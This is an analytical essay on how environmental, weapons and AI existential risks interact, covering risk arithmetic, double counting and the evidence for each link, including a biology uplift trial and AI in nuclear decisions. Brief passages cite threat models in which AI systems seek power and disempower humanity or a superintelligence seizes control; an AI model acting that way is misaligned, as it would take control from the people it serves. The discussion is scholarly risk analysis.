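Politicians and journalists often call a set of interacting crises a polycrisis. In a 2024 article, Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and four colleagues define a global polycrisis more exactly, as crises in several global systems, such as food, energy and security, that become causally entangled and significantly worsen humanity's prospects. Together, the crises cause different and usually greater harm than they would have caused separately. A polycrisis consists of crises already under way, whereas a risk may never materialise. It also need not come close to causing extinction, so a year of soaring food prices, fuel shortages and riots could qualify.

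Critics complain that the word "polycrisis" is vague, and its defenders largely agree. Lawrence (2024) writes in *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene* that loose and haphazard uses of the concept get in the way of knowledge. The Cascade Institute, where Lawrence works, concedes in *Polycrisis* that the label is underdefined. They want to define it properly because crises interact in ways that few people understand, and a clear concept could prompt scientists to find out how. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who says he is only slightly more sympathetic to the idea than its sceptics, thinks its proponents mean more than "just history happening". On his reading, they believe that a more connected world is vulnerable to more connected failures.

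*More than a buzzword?* (2026), a study published in *Sustainability Science*, examines how far experts agree about the term "polycrisis". Fifty experts sorted statements about polycrises, and the analysis found four distinct views among them. All of them rejected the idea that the word is a mere buzzword, but they disagreed about what drives a polycrisis and how much to trust existing knowledge. In its summary of the study, the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2026) attributes some of the confusion to the word's history as a policy slogan that scholars later adopted. The disagreement about causes is the more informative result, because people who work on a subject rarely call it empty.

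That disagreement matters in practice because solving one crisis could relieve several others if each worsens the next, but does little for them if they only share roots, as in the simplest reading of ASRA's account. Calculating total risk therefore requires knowing which kind of interaction is involved, which the term "polycrisis" doesn't specify.

### Total risk with and without correlation

Humanity gets through the century only if it escapes every existential risk. Two risks are independent when the occurrence of one tells you nothing about the other. In that case, you can multiply the chances of escaping each. If the risks have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then:

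total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

Two independent risks of 10% each give a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or 19%. Adding them gives 20% because it counts twice the 1% of cases in which both catastrophes would happen. Humanity can go extinct only once, so each probability must be the chance that the catastrophe would happen if no other had happened first.

For two risks that are not independent, the total is *p*₁ + *p*₂ minus the probability that both strike. Imagine 100 equally likely versions of the coming century, with each risk striking in ten. If the risks always coincide, they strike in the same ten versions, and the other 90 are safe. If they never coincide, they strike in 20 different versions, and only 80 are safe.

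| Relation between two 10% risks | Both would strike | Total risk | Total after removing one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| Always coincide | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Exclude each other | 0% | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

Humanity can lose everything only once, so the total risk is lowest when the disasters fall in the same centuries and leave more centuries free of them. This holds only if the separate probabilities stay at 10%. A new trigger would raise at least one of them, and usually the total too.

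The gain of zero also assumes that removing one risk leaves the other unchanged. Suppose instead that one catastrophe always triggers the other, which has no other cause. Removing the first would then remove both and reduce total risk by the full 10 points, while removing only the second would not reduce it at all. If both had a common cause, removing that cause would also reduce total risk by 10 points. Predicting what an intervention would achieve therefore requires knowing what causes the risks, because their correlation is not enough.

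Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, he suggests comparing the total risk for independent, fully correlated and fully anti-correlated risks as a check. His estimates give a total of about 18% if the risks are independent. The total falls to 10%, his figure for AI, if every smaller risk strikes only in centuries when AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway. It rises to about 19% if no two risks ever coincide. Assuming independence could therefore overstate the total by as much as 8 percentage points but understate it by only about 1, provided the separate estimates are right and already include the effects of any triggers.

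The gain from removing a risk also depends on the size of the other risks, which is why it is 9 points rather than 10 in the independent case. The philosopher Adam Elga notes that the difference is modest when humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving each risk.

These calculations treat all existential catastrophes as about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, another entry in the forum's wiki, defends this on the grounds that extinction and permanent collapse are both incalculably worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential, so the difference between them is minor by comparison. The entry makes an exception for a future with astronomical suffering, which would be much worse than extinction. According to the entry, total risk can also make a technology such as AI look worse than it is, because the measure includes the technology's danger but not any help it gives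 humanity in reaching its potential.

### How a small direct risk can hide a larger one

If one risk changes the probability of another, the figures that go into the total need to include that change. Here is an example with invented numbers. Severe environmental stress has a 30% chance of occurring this century. The risk of an existential catastrophe from weapons is 2% without the stress and 5% with it. The overall weapons risk is then:

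0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.4% + 1.5% = 2.9%

If the stress could not occur, the weapons risk would be 2%, so 0.9 percentage points of the weapons risk depend on the stress. The arithmetic is the same whether the stress causes more wars or makes civilisation less likely to recover from them.

Now suppose the environmental stress also has a direct risk of 0.1%, the figure Ord gives for climate change. Preventing the stress would lower the total risk from about 3% to 2%. But a list that puts each catastrophe in a single class might show 0.1% for the environment and 2.9% for weapons, so a reader could underestimate the benefit of preventing the stress by a factor of ten.

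The result depends heavily on how much the stress raises the weapons risk. If the stress raised that risk from 2% to only 2.2%, it would add 0.06 percentage points to total risk, less than its direct risk. The calculation shows that a source with a small direct risk can add more to total risk by raising other risks, but evidence is needed to determine whether environmental damage does this.

### Double counting

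In the same example, eliminating the weapons risk would lower the total risk by 2.9 percentage points, and preventing the stress would lower it by 1. These reductions add up to 3.9 points, although the total risk is about 3%. The extra 0.9 points come from catastrophes that need both the stress and the weapons, which are counted twice because removing either would prevent them.

Ord also explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that the contributions of risks and risk factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total. Once one is removed, removing another may reduce the total by less than its estimated contribution. In this example, preventing the stress and eliminating the weapons risk together lower total risk by 3 points, whichever comes first. If governments prevent the stress first, that lowers the total by 1 point, and eliminating the remaining weapons risk lowers it by 2. If they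 eliminate the weapons risk first, that lowers the total by 2.9 points, and preventing the stress then lowers it by only 0.1.

Contributions that sum to more than the total can therefore be correct, provided nobody presents the sum as the total risk. One way to make them add up is to average each gain over the two possible orders, which gives weapons 2.45 points and the environment 0.55, for a total of 3. These shares would work in a pie chart, but they are a poor guide to action. A government deciding whether to prevent the stress needs to know the 1 point it would save if nothing else changed, rather than the environment's 0.55-point share.

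The same calculation should include a remedy's side effects. Suppose governments prevent the stress by building nuclear power stations all over the world, and the spread of enrichment technology raises the weapons risk from 2% to 2.5%. The total risk then falls from 3% to 2.5% instead of 2%, so the side effect cancels half the gain. If the weapons risk had risen to 3%, the total would not have fallen at all.

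## Evidence of interaction between environment, weapons and AI

Judging whether a source's indirect effects outweigh its direct risk requires evidence of how strongly it affects each of the other sources. Researchers have measured a few of these links through observation or experiment, and modelled others, mostly with climate simulations. The rest are untested conjectures, where someone has described how the link would work and perhaps given reasons to expect it.

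### Environmental stress and war

A warmer climate is usually said to lead to war by disrupting food supplies. A drought ruins a harvest, prices rise, and people who can no longer afford to eat may riot, move or take up arms. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, report that some empirical links are emerging between sudden rises in food prices and political violence. Even a small fall in the harvest of a staple crop can raise its price disproportionately, but they expect violence mainly where politics is already unstable and the government is weak.

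It is hard to measure how much of the violence comes from the climate. Countries with frequent droughts are often poor, and poverty may cause civil wars by itself, so comparing dry countries with wet ones proves little. Comparing one region's dry years with its normal years is better, because its history and government stay much the same. But this measures the effect of a single bad year, and the effect of decades of warming could be worse (if food reserves run down) or milder (if farmers switch crops). A researcher who studies droughts only in places known for violence will also miss the droughts that led only to poor harvests.

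Some past societies faced longer stress. In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) write that rapid climate change seems to have helped cause the collapse of the Maya, the Khmer and Old Kingdom Egypt. They think modern society may be even more vulnerable because its parts depend so heavily on one another. That is possible, but interdependence can also help, because modern societies can make up for a poor harvest with grain from another continent, which the Maya could not do.

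Even a firm link between drought and fighting would not explain most of the steps that lead to nuclear war. Suppose a quarter of the danger of nuclear war comes from disputes that hunger or water shortages could inflame, and warming makes those disputes a fifth more likely to turn nuclear. The total danger rises by only a twentieth, because false alarms and quarrels over territory are as likely as before. That adds 1 in 20,000 to Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. These inputs are guesses, but with an effect this small, environmental stress would probably have to affect pandemics as well, or make it much harder to recover from a war, to raise the weapons risk from 2% to 5% as in the earlier invented example.

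Tang and Kemp cite research showing that climate hazards made it harder for governments to respond effectively to COVID-19. A government coping with floods would presumably struggle to respond to an engineered virus for the same reasons. It is unclear how much this matters for extinction risk, since COVID-19 was far less deadly than the pathogens in extinction scenarios.

Governments might also fight over stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Baum and colleagues imagine a coalition of hot countries in Asia and Africa cooling the planet while Russia, which might prefer a warmer one, objects. The United States has already used weather for military ends, seeding clouds during the Vietnam War to prolong the monsoon and disrupt North Vietnamese supply lines. Tang and Kemp doubt that anyone would use aerosol injection as a weapon,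 because it is too imprecise. They think it could plausibly contribute to a large conflict, perhaps even a nuclear one, but consider it impossible to predict whether disputes over spraying would grow into a war.

### Nuclear winter on a damaged planet

Environmental damage could also make a nuclear war worse without making it more likely. Jehn (2023), in *Anthropocene Under Dark Skies*, asks how nuclear winter would combine with the damage people have already done to the planet, taking the planetary boundaries one at a time. The paper is exploratory and draws on other people's models, and Jehn knew of no earlier work on this question. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (2024) finds that humanity has already crossed six of the nine boundaries, and has moved further past every one that was already crossed in the previous assessment.

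Biodiversity is the clearest case for protecting nature. Jehn argues that more diverse ecosystems would be more likely to survive a nuclear winter, which would probably outlast the cooling from a volcanic eruption, and would recover sooner afterwards. Jehn also sees no direct disadvantage in conserving them. Fisheries are a more concrete example. Research by Scherrer and colleagues, which Jehn cites, found that ending overfishing now would leave more food in the sea for a nuclear winter.

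Warming has a more complicated effect, because it would offset some of the cooling from a nuclear war. Jehn cites an estimate that a full nuclear war would lower the average temperature by about 9 °C at its worst. If the planet had first warmed by 3 °C, the same drop would leave it 6 °C below the pre-industrial level instead of 9 °C. But farmers would by then have adapted their crops to the warmer climate, and those crops would still face the full 9 °C drop. Survivors would also have to rebuild in a very warm world once the soot cleared. Jehn adds that a world ravaged by climate change would probably be more prone to nuclear war, but does not estimate by how much.

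Some pollution could help during a nuclear winter. Farmers have overused nitrogen fertiliser for decades, and Jehn suggests that the surplus could serve as a store of nutrients. This may be true, but it is a weak reason to keep overusing fertiliser, which harms lakes and seas.

The evidence for war's effects on the environment is much stronger. A full nuclear war might put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air within a week, whereas all ordinary sources together emit 4 to 22 million tonnes a year. Jehn cites simulations in which this soot destroys up to 75% of the ozone layer. The soot would at first block most ultraviolet light, but as it cleared, the UV index would reach 35 to 45. Health advice is to stay indoors when the index is above 11. The ozone layer would take 12 to 15 years to recover.

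Marine life would suffer too. The oceans have been growing more acidic for two centuries, but in the simulations, colder water makes them less acidic within about a year. Marine life would have to adjust to this sudden change and then to its reversal as the water warmed again. Cold water also absorbs more carbon dioxide, which leaves less of the carbonate that shellfish and corals need to build their shells and skeletons.

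These results come from physical models that researchers can check against volcanic eruptions and laboratory chemistry, though they depend on disputed estimates of how much soot a war would produce. Nobody has a comparable model of how a damaged ecosystem would respond to ten years of reduced sunlight. Jehn's argument about biodiversity is plausible, but a government could not use it to estimate how many lives protecting a given area of forest would save.

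### AI and biological weapons

AI could help somebody make a biological weapon by explaining steps that would otherwise take years of training to learn. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, there were no credible claims by September 2025 that AI models were suggesting new ways to make such weapons, so the immediate concern is that AI makes known methods easier to follow. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, already outperform experts on some written biology tests, but these tests do not measure whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory.

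Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could use both, including leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers (filters meant to catch dangerous requests) switched off. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

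Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. That difference is well within the range of chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group.

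In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

In the trial, 73 of the 77 people who had these models failed at the main outcome, which is good evidence that the models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. But the trial provides little evidence that the models gave no help, because only nine people finished the three central tasks, and a trial with so few successes can easily miss a real effect. For the main outcome, the results are consistent with AI reducing the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, raising it to more than two and a half times that rate, or anything in between.

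The AI users got stuck because the models, although they gave usable instructions for growing cells, often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials on a later task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI users thought less of the models' help by the end than near the start. The models in the trial date from the middle of 2025, and better ones might make fewer of these mistakes. The participants were also beginners working alone. A trained biologist might get more out of a model by spotting its errors, or less because there would be less to learn.

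If AI multiplied the chance of a release by 1.4 in the earlier example of a terrorist virus, the risk of extinction would rise from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 3,600. But even a real increase in laboratory success might not raise the chance of a release by as much, because terrorists would also need money, materials and secrecy, and Hong and colleagues supplied their participants with a laboratory.

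### AI and nuclear decisions

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to strike back. Clarke (2022), in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, suggests that AI could undermine this by making it easier to find and destroy previously secure launch sites. A government that feared losing its missiles might then be readier to launch them on an uncertain warning. This could happen even if the enemy's AI did not work, as long as the government believed it did.

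Clarke also worries about handing military decisions to machines. Two automated systems could respond to each other faster than any officer could follow, and turn a minor clash into a major one that neither government intended. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, describes a United Nations study that lists miscalculation, escalation and proliferation as the main dangers of AI for global security. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, add cyberwarfare. They think a state might be more tempted to strike first if it could better protect its own secrets or steal more of its enemy's.

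All of these are arguments about incentives, and it is difficult to see how anyone could measure the effect directly, because researchers cannot randomly assign AI to some nuclear crises and not others. Simulated crises can show that a system recommends escalation where experienced officers would not, which would be a good reason to keep it out of real decisions. They provide less evidence about the chance of war, because players know that nobody will die and a real government could ignore the recommendation.

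Even a small increase in risk from automation could matter. Tang and Kemp cite a model based on historical data that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year, or about 36% over fifty years. If automation raised the yearly figure by a tenth, the chance over fifty years would be about 39%. The baseline is very uncertain, since estimates of this kind are few and vary. Automation could also reduce the risk if software recognised a flock of birds or a faulty sensor more reliably than a tired officer. I know of no way to add up these effects without data on how armies really use such systems.

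### Rivalry and the pace of AI development

Military rivalry could make misaligned AI more likely, because governments that expect AI to decide the next war have a reason to race to develop it without careful testing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote a United States commission on AI and national security as warning that the country's technological lead, "the backbone of its economic and military power", was under threat. They also fear that such a race would take attention and money away from other dangers.

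The commission's warning is evidence that officials think about AI in terms of rivalry, but it does not show that anyone tested a system less carefully as a result. Showing that would require comparing projects under heavy competitive pressure with similar projects under less pressure, and the most relevant military projects are secret. Armies also have some reason to be careful, because a weapon they cannot control is dangerous to them.

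It is also unclear how much of the haste in AI development comes from weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that companies can race against one another, or against a state, and be just as tempted to cut corners. A treaty that ended the military competition would leave the commercial competition in place. Attributing all the danger from this haste to weapons therefore overstates the link between weapons and AI risk.

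### AI and the environment

AI affects the climate through the electricity that data centres use. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. They also report that the technology industry produced between 3% and 3.6% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. Neither figure is a good guide to what AI emits now, because the first describes a model that is tiny by current standards and the second covers far more than AI.

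A data centre that drew one gigawatt all year from gas-fired power stations would cause roughly 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, assuming 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The world emits a little under 40 billion tonnes a year, so a hundred such data centres would add about 1%. They would add much less if they ran on nuclear or solar power.

AI could also reduce emissions, for example by helping engineers balance a power grid or design better batteries. Cutting the world's emissions by 1% would offset the emissions of those hundred data centres. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that companies also use AI to find and extract oil and gas. They deliberately say little about AI's benefits, so their paper cannot show whether AI helps or harms the climate overall.

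AI's effect on emissions may not matter much for existential risk. If AI raised emissions by 1%, and climate risk rose in proportion, Ord's 0.1% estimate of the direct risk from climate change would rise by 0.001 percentage points. The risk from extreme warming could rise faster than emissions, but even an increase ten times larger would be tiny compared with Ord's 10% estimate for AI itself.

AI may harm climate policy more than it directly harms the climate. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that these systems promote misleading claims because anger and novelty keep people watching. Voters who disagree about whether the planet is warming are unlikely to agree on a carbon tax. The misinformation is well documented, but its effect on emissions is much harder to establish because climate policy was contentious long before these systems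 existed.

Environmental damage might also make AI more dangerous by distracting governments from regulating it. Ord suggests that this strain could raise the risk from AI by a tenth, but that figure is a guess. COVID-19 is a loose parallel, since some writers cited by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen complained that the pandemic drew attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. However, regulation depends on more than attention, and a government can still pass a law on AI during a drought.

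### Three accounts of AI as a cause of other risks

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen combine many of these links in a diagram that runs from present-day AI to each of the main existential risks. Some arrows are direct, such as the one from AI to engineered pathogens, while others pass through something else that AI affects, such as relations between states or the quality of public information. They mainly argue that AI can raise existential risk without ever reaching human-level intelligence. The diagram supports this as a possibility, but it doesn't show how strong each link is, so a reader cannot tell whether disinformation matters more or less than an arms race, or by how much.

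Clarke's typology covers similar ground but separates four ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe:

- AI systems seek power for themselves and permanently disempower humanity.
- AI worsens another existential risk, for example by making it easier to design a deadly pathogen.
- AI worsens a risk factor, such as conflict or people's ability to tell what is true.
- Powerful AI systems come into conflict with one another and cause suffering on a very large scale.

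Only the first and last headings require AI systems with goals of their own. The second and third are interactions, and Clarke separates them by how bad the result is. A war that AI contributes to belongs under the second if civilisation never recovers from it, and under the third if it only destroys the trust that countries need to deal with other dangers. Clarke admits in a reply to a reader that this boundary is fuzzy, and nobody could know when a war starts which heading it will belong under.

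*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock, which might be quite modest, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

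Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040, in which no single AI system has the goal of causing a catastrophe. AI-made propaganda has destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot calm them because nobody believes official statements any more, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

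Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is much more tightly connected, so a collapse in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains why the collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors would still have books, tools and farmland, and the blackout would stop many of the AI systems that had caused the trouble. She also responds to the objection that so many interacting causes are too complex to predict, arguing that the complexity is realistic and shows what governments should monitor. That is fair, but a theory in which almost any disruption can contribute to collapse is hard to disprove, and she leaves testing it with simulations to later work.

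### The double catastrophe

Baum and colleagues describe one interaction in much more detail. In their scenario, governments fail to cut emissions and turn to stratospheric aerosol injection, which is tempting because it costs perhaps only a few billion dollars a year and could be ready within about ten years. The planet stays cool while carbon dioxide continues to build up. The particles fall out of the air within a few years, so aircraft have to keep replacing them. Then a pandemic or nuclear war leaves society unable to do so.

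The hidden warming now arrives rapidly, which researchers call termination shock. Baum and colleagues cite simulations in which temperatures rise by about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate when they wrote. The shock would hit people already struggling to survive the first disaster, so Baum and colleagues call the sequence a double catastrophe.

Baum and colleagues imagine survivors living in isolated farming communities after a pandemic. These people could manage without tractors or fertiliser, as most farmers in history did. But in a climate that changed every few years, they would not know what to plant, and might not have the right seeds if they did. The scientists who could have advised them would probably be gone. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out extinction, but they think the survivors might adapt and rebuild. They stress that almost nothing is known about how a collapsed society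 would cope.

If many countries were able to continue the spraying, the first disaster would have to be enormous to stop it. Neither world war would have been enough, because each left countries such as the United States with their industry intact. If only one country did the spraying, a local war or economic crisis could stop it, but the rest of the world could then take over.

Critics of this scenario argue that governments would have the time and money to restart. Tang and Kemp estimate that the shock would take several months to set in, and some critics calculate that the major economies could still afford the programme after losing three quarters of their output. If the spraying masked only a few tenths of a degree, there would be little shock. Tang and Kemp reply that governments do not behave so sensibly in a crisis. They cite an estimate that three billion more doses of COVID-19 vaccine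 would have brought 17.4 trillion dollars in benefits for at most 120 billion in costs, yet production stayed too low. They also expect countries to start spraying in an emergency, when there would be a lot of warming to mask. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* mentions possible effects as severe as the collapse of a major Atlantic current, but also notes disagreement about how serious and manageable the shock would be.

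Soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet just as the spraying stopped. Temperatures might plunge and then shoot up as both the soot and the sprayed particles cleared. Tang and Kemp found no study that combines models of nuclear winter and termination shock, so the size of the swing is unknown. AI could also play a role, since Tang and Kemp expect the aircraft and monitoring systems to depend on complex software, which would make them a target for cyberattacks.

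Baum and colleagues conclude that, on their assumptions, governments should spray only if this makes the permanent destruction of advanced civilisation less likely than it would be under ordinary climate change. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a disaster large enough to stop the spraying, and that survivors would fail to recover in 5% of cases without termination shock and 20% with it. Spraying then adds 2% × 15%, or 0.3 percentage points, to existential risk. Ord's estimates of the existential risk from climate change, including its indirect effects, add up to between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. If spraying removed all of that risk, it would be worth doing at the top of the range but not at the bottom. Cutting emissions avoids this dilemma because it leaves less warming for spraying to mask.

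### How strong the evidence is for each link

In many of the links, the first step is well supported but the last is conjecture, so the table labels the two separately where their level of support differs.

| Link | How it would work | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment to war | Failed harvests raise food prices and cause violence | Links between food prices and unrest, which Tang and Kemp call emerging | Measured for local violence; conjectured for nuclear war |
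| Environment to pandemics | Climate disasters hamper the response | Experience during COVID-19 | Measured for a much milder pandemic; conjectured for an engineered one |
| Environment to nuclear winter | Damaged ecosystems and overfished seas leave survivors with less food | Fisheries research cited by Jehn | Modelled for fisheries; conjectured for biodiversity |
| Nuclear war to environment | Soot cools the planet and destroys ozone | Climate simulations | Modelled |
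| AI to biological weapons | AI helps beginners with laboratory work | The trial by Hong and colleagues, with no significant difference on the main outcome | Measured for beginners using mid-2025 models; conjectured for skilled groups |
| AI to nuclear war | AI exposes hidden weapons or speeds up escalation | Arguments by Clarke and by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Conjectured |
| Military rivalry to AI | Governments hurry and test less | Official statements about competition | Conjectured |
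| AI to environment | Data centres use electricity; AI also helps save it | Estimates of emissions | Measured in part for emissions; conjectured for existential risk |
| Environment to AI | Overstretched governments neglect AI | Ord's guess | Conjectured |
| Many AI harms to collapse | Small disruptions weaken society until a shock breaks it | The 2040 scenario by Kasirzadeh | Conjectured |
| Collapse to termination shock | Survivors cannot continue geoengineering | Climate simulations cited by Baum and colleagues | Modelled for the warming; conjectured for the survivors' fate |

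## The argument for analysing the three sources together

Torres recommends that people understand and handle environmental degradation, weapons and AI jointly. Joint analysis means studying several risks in one model or assessment, with their interactions included. The case for it needs four premises:

1. The three classes change one another's probability or severity.
2. These changes are large enough to alter the total risk or the ranking of the classes.
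3. Studies of single risks leave the changes out.
4. Joint analysis can capture them at an acceptable cost.

Someone can accept that the three sources affect one another and still reject the conclusion that they should be analysed together. The price of fuel affects the price of bread, for example, but economists can still study fuel by itself. Most of the disagreement is about how large the effects between the sources are and the resources needed to study them.

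### Mass extinctions as an analogy

Many of the proposed links between the three classes are still conjectures, but geologists know of times when several stresses affected life on Earth at the same time. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that some past mass extinctions were probably so severe because these stresses reinforced one another.

At the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, the planet warmed, methane escaped into the air, and the oceans became more acidic and lost oxygen. Flood basalts, huge lava flows that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, probably played a large part. Carbon dioxide from eruptions warms the planet and acidifies the sea. Warm water holds less oxygen, and warming can release methane, which causes more warming. An animal that could have survived warmer water alone might have died if the water was also acidic and short of oxygen.

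At the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, an asteroid ten kilometres across hit a planet already under stress from the lava flows of the Deccan Traps in India.

The Permian stresses seem to have come largely from one source, so they resemble climate change harming harvests, rivers and oceans at once. They are evidence that environmental damage can compound, but not that environmental damage and weapons would worsen each other. The Cretaceous extinction is a closer parallel, because the eruptions and the asteroid had separate origins, as warming and a nuclear war might. However, ÓhÉigeartaigh calls the asteroid the leading candidate for its cause, and if the impact was enough by itself, the eruptions may have added little.

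Looking only at the mass extinctions is also misleading. Flood basalts occur roughly once every 20 to 30 million years, so about 17 to 25 should have occurred in the past 500 million years. They played a significant part in three of the five mass extinctions in that period. Most of these enormous eruptions therefore did not combine with anything else to cause a mass extinction.

The analogy understates today's danger in one respect. If each flood basalt lasted half a million years, one would be under way only about 2% of the time, so an asteroid would rarely strike during one. By contrast, climate change, nuclear weapons and advanced AI coincide because the same industrial societies produced all three within a few generations.

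People can prepare for a danger in ways that no Permian animal could, but they can also respond badly, for example by going to war over environmental change. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes Kareiva and Carranza's view that the greatest existential risk comes from "the interconnections of stresses and the way we respond" to environmental shocks. People in cities also depend on supplies from far away, and Martin Rees has warned that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if a catastrophe cut off their power and food.

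The mass extinctions therefore support the first premise only in a general way. They make it plausible that separate disasters can compound, but they provide no estimate of how much a drought raises the chance of nuclear war.

The three classes of risk would be worth comparing even if they did not affect one another. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk often ignore background risk, the danger from everything else. Suppose climate researchers prevent a catastrophe this century. If the remaining risk is 1% in every later century, humanity can expect to survive about 99 more centuries. If it is 20%, humanity can expect only 4. The same achievement is worth about 25 times as much in the first case, so the researchers cannot value their work without knowing about the other dangers.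 They need comparable estimates of each risk to do this, but not a model of how the risks interact.

### How large the effects could be

One objection to the second premise is that human extinction is very hard to cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh says this is true even of several threats combined, because a catastrophe would have to reach people in nearly every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children.

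If a nuclear winter killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people, and a pandemic then killed 99% of the survivors, about 800,000 people would still be alive. The true number might be lower, because hungry people are less able to fight off an infection, or higher, because famine survivors on remote islands would be among the hardest for the virus to reach.

This is a strong objection to claims about extinction but a weaker one to claims about permanent collapse. The 800,000 survivors would be scattered, and the second disaster might have killed the last people who knew how to run a power station or breed crops. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world so weakened by nuclear war that it might lack the resources to divert an asteroid. He also argues that a civilisation that deals well with pandemics, nuclear weapons and environmental damage will have more money, foresight and ability to cooperate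 when it meets a threat that could kill everyone. This argument holds even if the earlier disasters would come nowhere near causing extinction.

Another objection is that the direct risk from AI outweighs every interaction. Ord's figures support this objection on the ranking of the three sources. Even with his highest guess for climate change as a risk factor, environmental risk reaches only 1.2%, compared with 3.4% for weapons and 10% for AI. Environmental damage also cannot become a larger source of risk than AI by making AI more dangerous. If it raised AI risk from 9% to 10%, preventing the damage would lower the risk by one percentage point, while making AI safe would remove all ten.

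But that one percentage point is five times the 0.2% direct risk that Ord assigns to environmental damage. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have more reason than others to care about anything that increases the danger, such as rivalry between great powers, even if they have no interest in how drought affects civil wars.

The objection is also weaker for someone with lower estimates of the risks. The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament put the risk of extinction at 0.38% from AI, about 0.08% from nuclear war and engineered pathogens together, and 1% from all causes. If environmental strain caused a tenth of that total risk, preventing it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, slightly more than eliminating both weapons risks but less than eliminating the risk from AI.

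Nobody has shown that environmental strain has an effect of that size, so the second premise is plausible but unproven. If the effects are small, specialists can safely work separately. An AI researcher might still check one or two of the largest outside influences, such as the chance of a war between great powers, and ignore the rest.

### What single-risk studies leave out

The physicist Len Fisher entered a competition for ideas on governing global catastrophic risks because he thought organisations were treating connected threats as separate. Fisher (2018), in *Global challenges*, complains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does not deal with plastic in the oceans, and that the 2018 World Health Summit discussed pandemics but left the health of the planet's natural systems off its agenda. The important question is whether anyone studies the connections between threats,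 and these examples are fairly weak evidence on that, since a body can have a narrow agenda because another covers the rest.

In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2024) grouped 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" by how many references they share. After removing irrelevant groups, they had ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics, and food security. They report that early researchers assessed large hazards separately and that later researchers criticised this as too simple. They want more work that crosses the clusters.

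However, they also find that the clusters often refer to one another and approach similar topics in different ways. Shared references are only a rough guide, because they show what researchers cite, not what they include in their calculations. A paper on AI and a paper on nuclear weapons could cite all the same works and still ignore each other's danger. The search would also have missed any study of drought and war that used neither phrase.

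Single-risk estimates can also include interactions without naming them. If someone estimates the chance of nuclear war from the number of past crises, the count includes any crisis that hunger or poverty helped to cause. The estimate may be about right, even though nobody can say how much of it depends on the environment. But an estimate based on past crises cannot include conditions that have never occurred, such as a nuclear crisis after 3 °C of warming or one in which AI systems advise both sides. These new combinations are the interactions that single-risk studies are most likely to miss.

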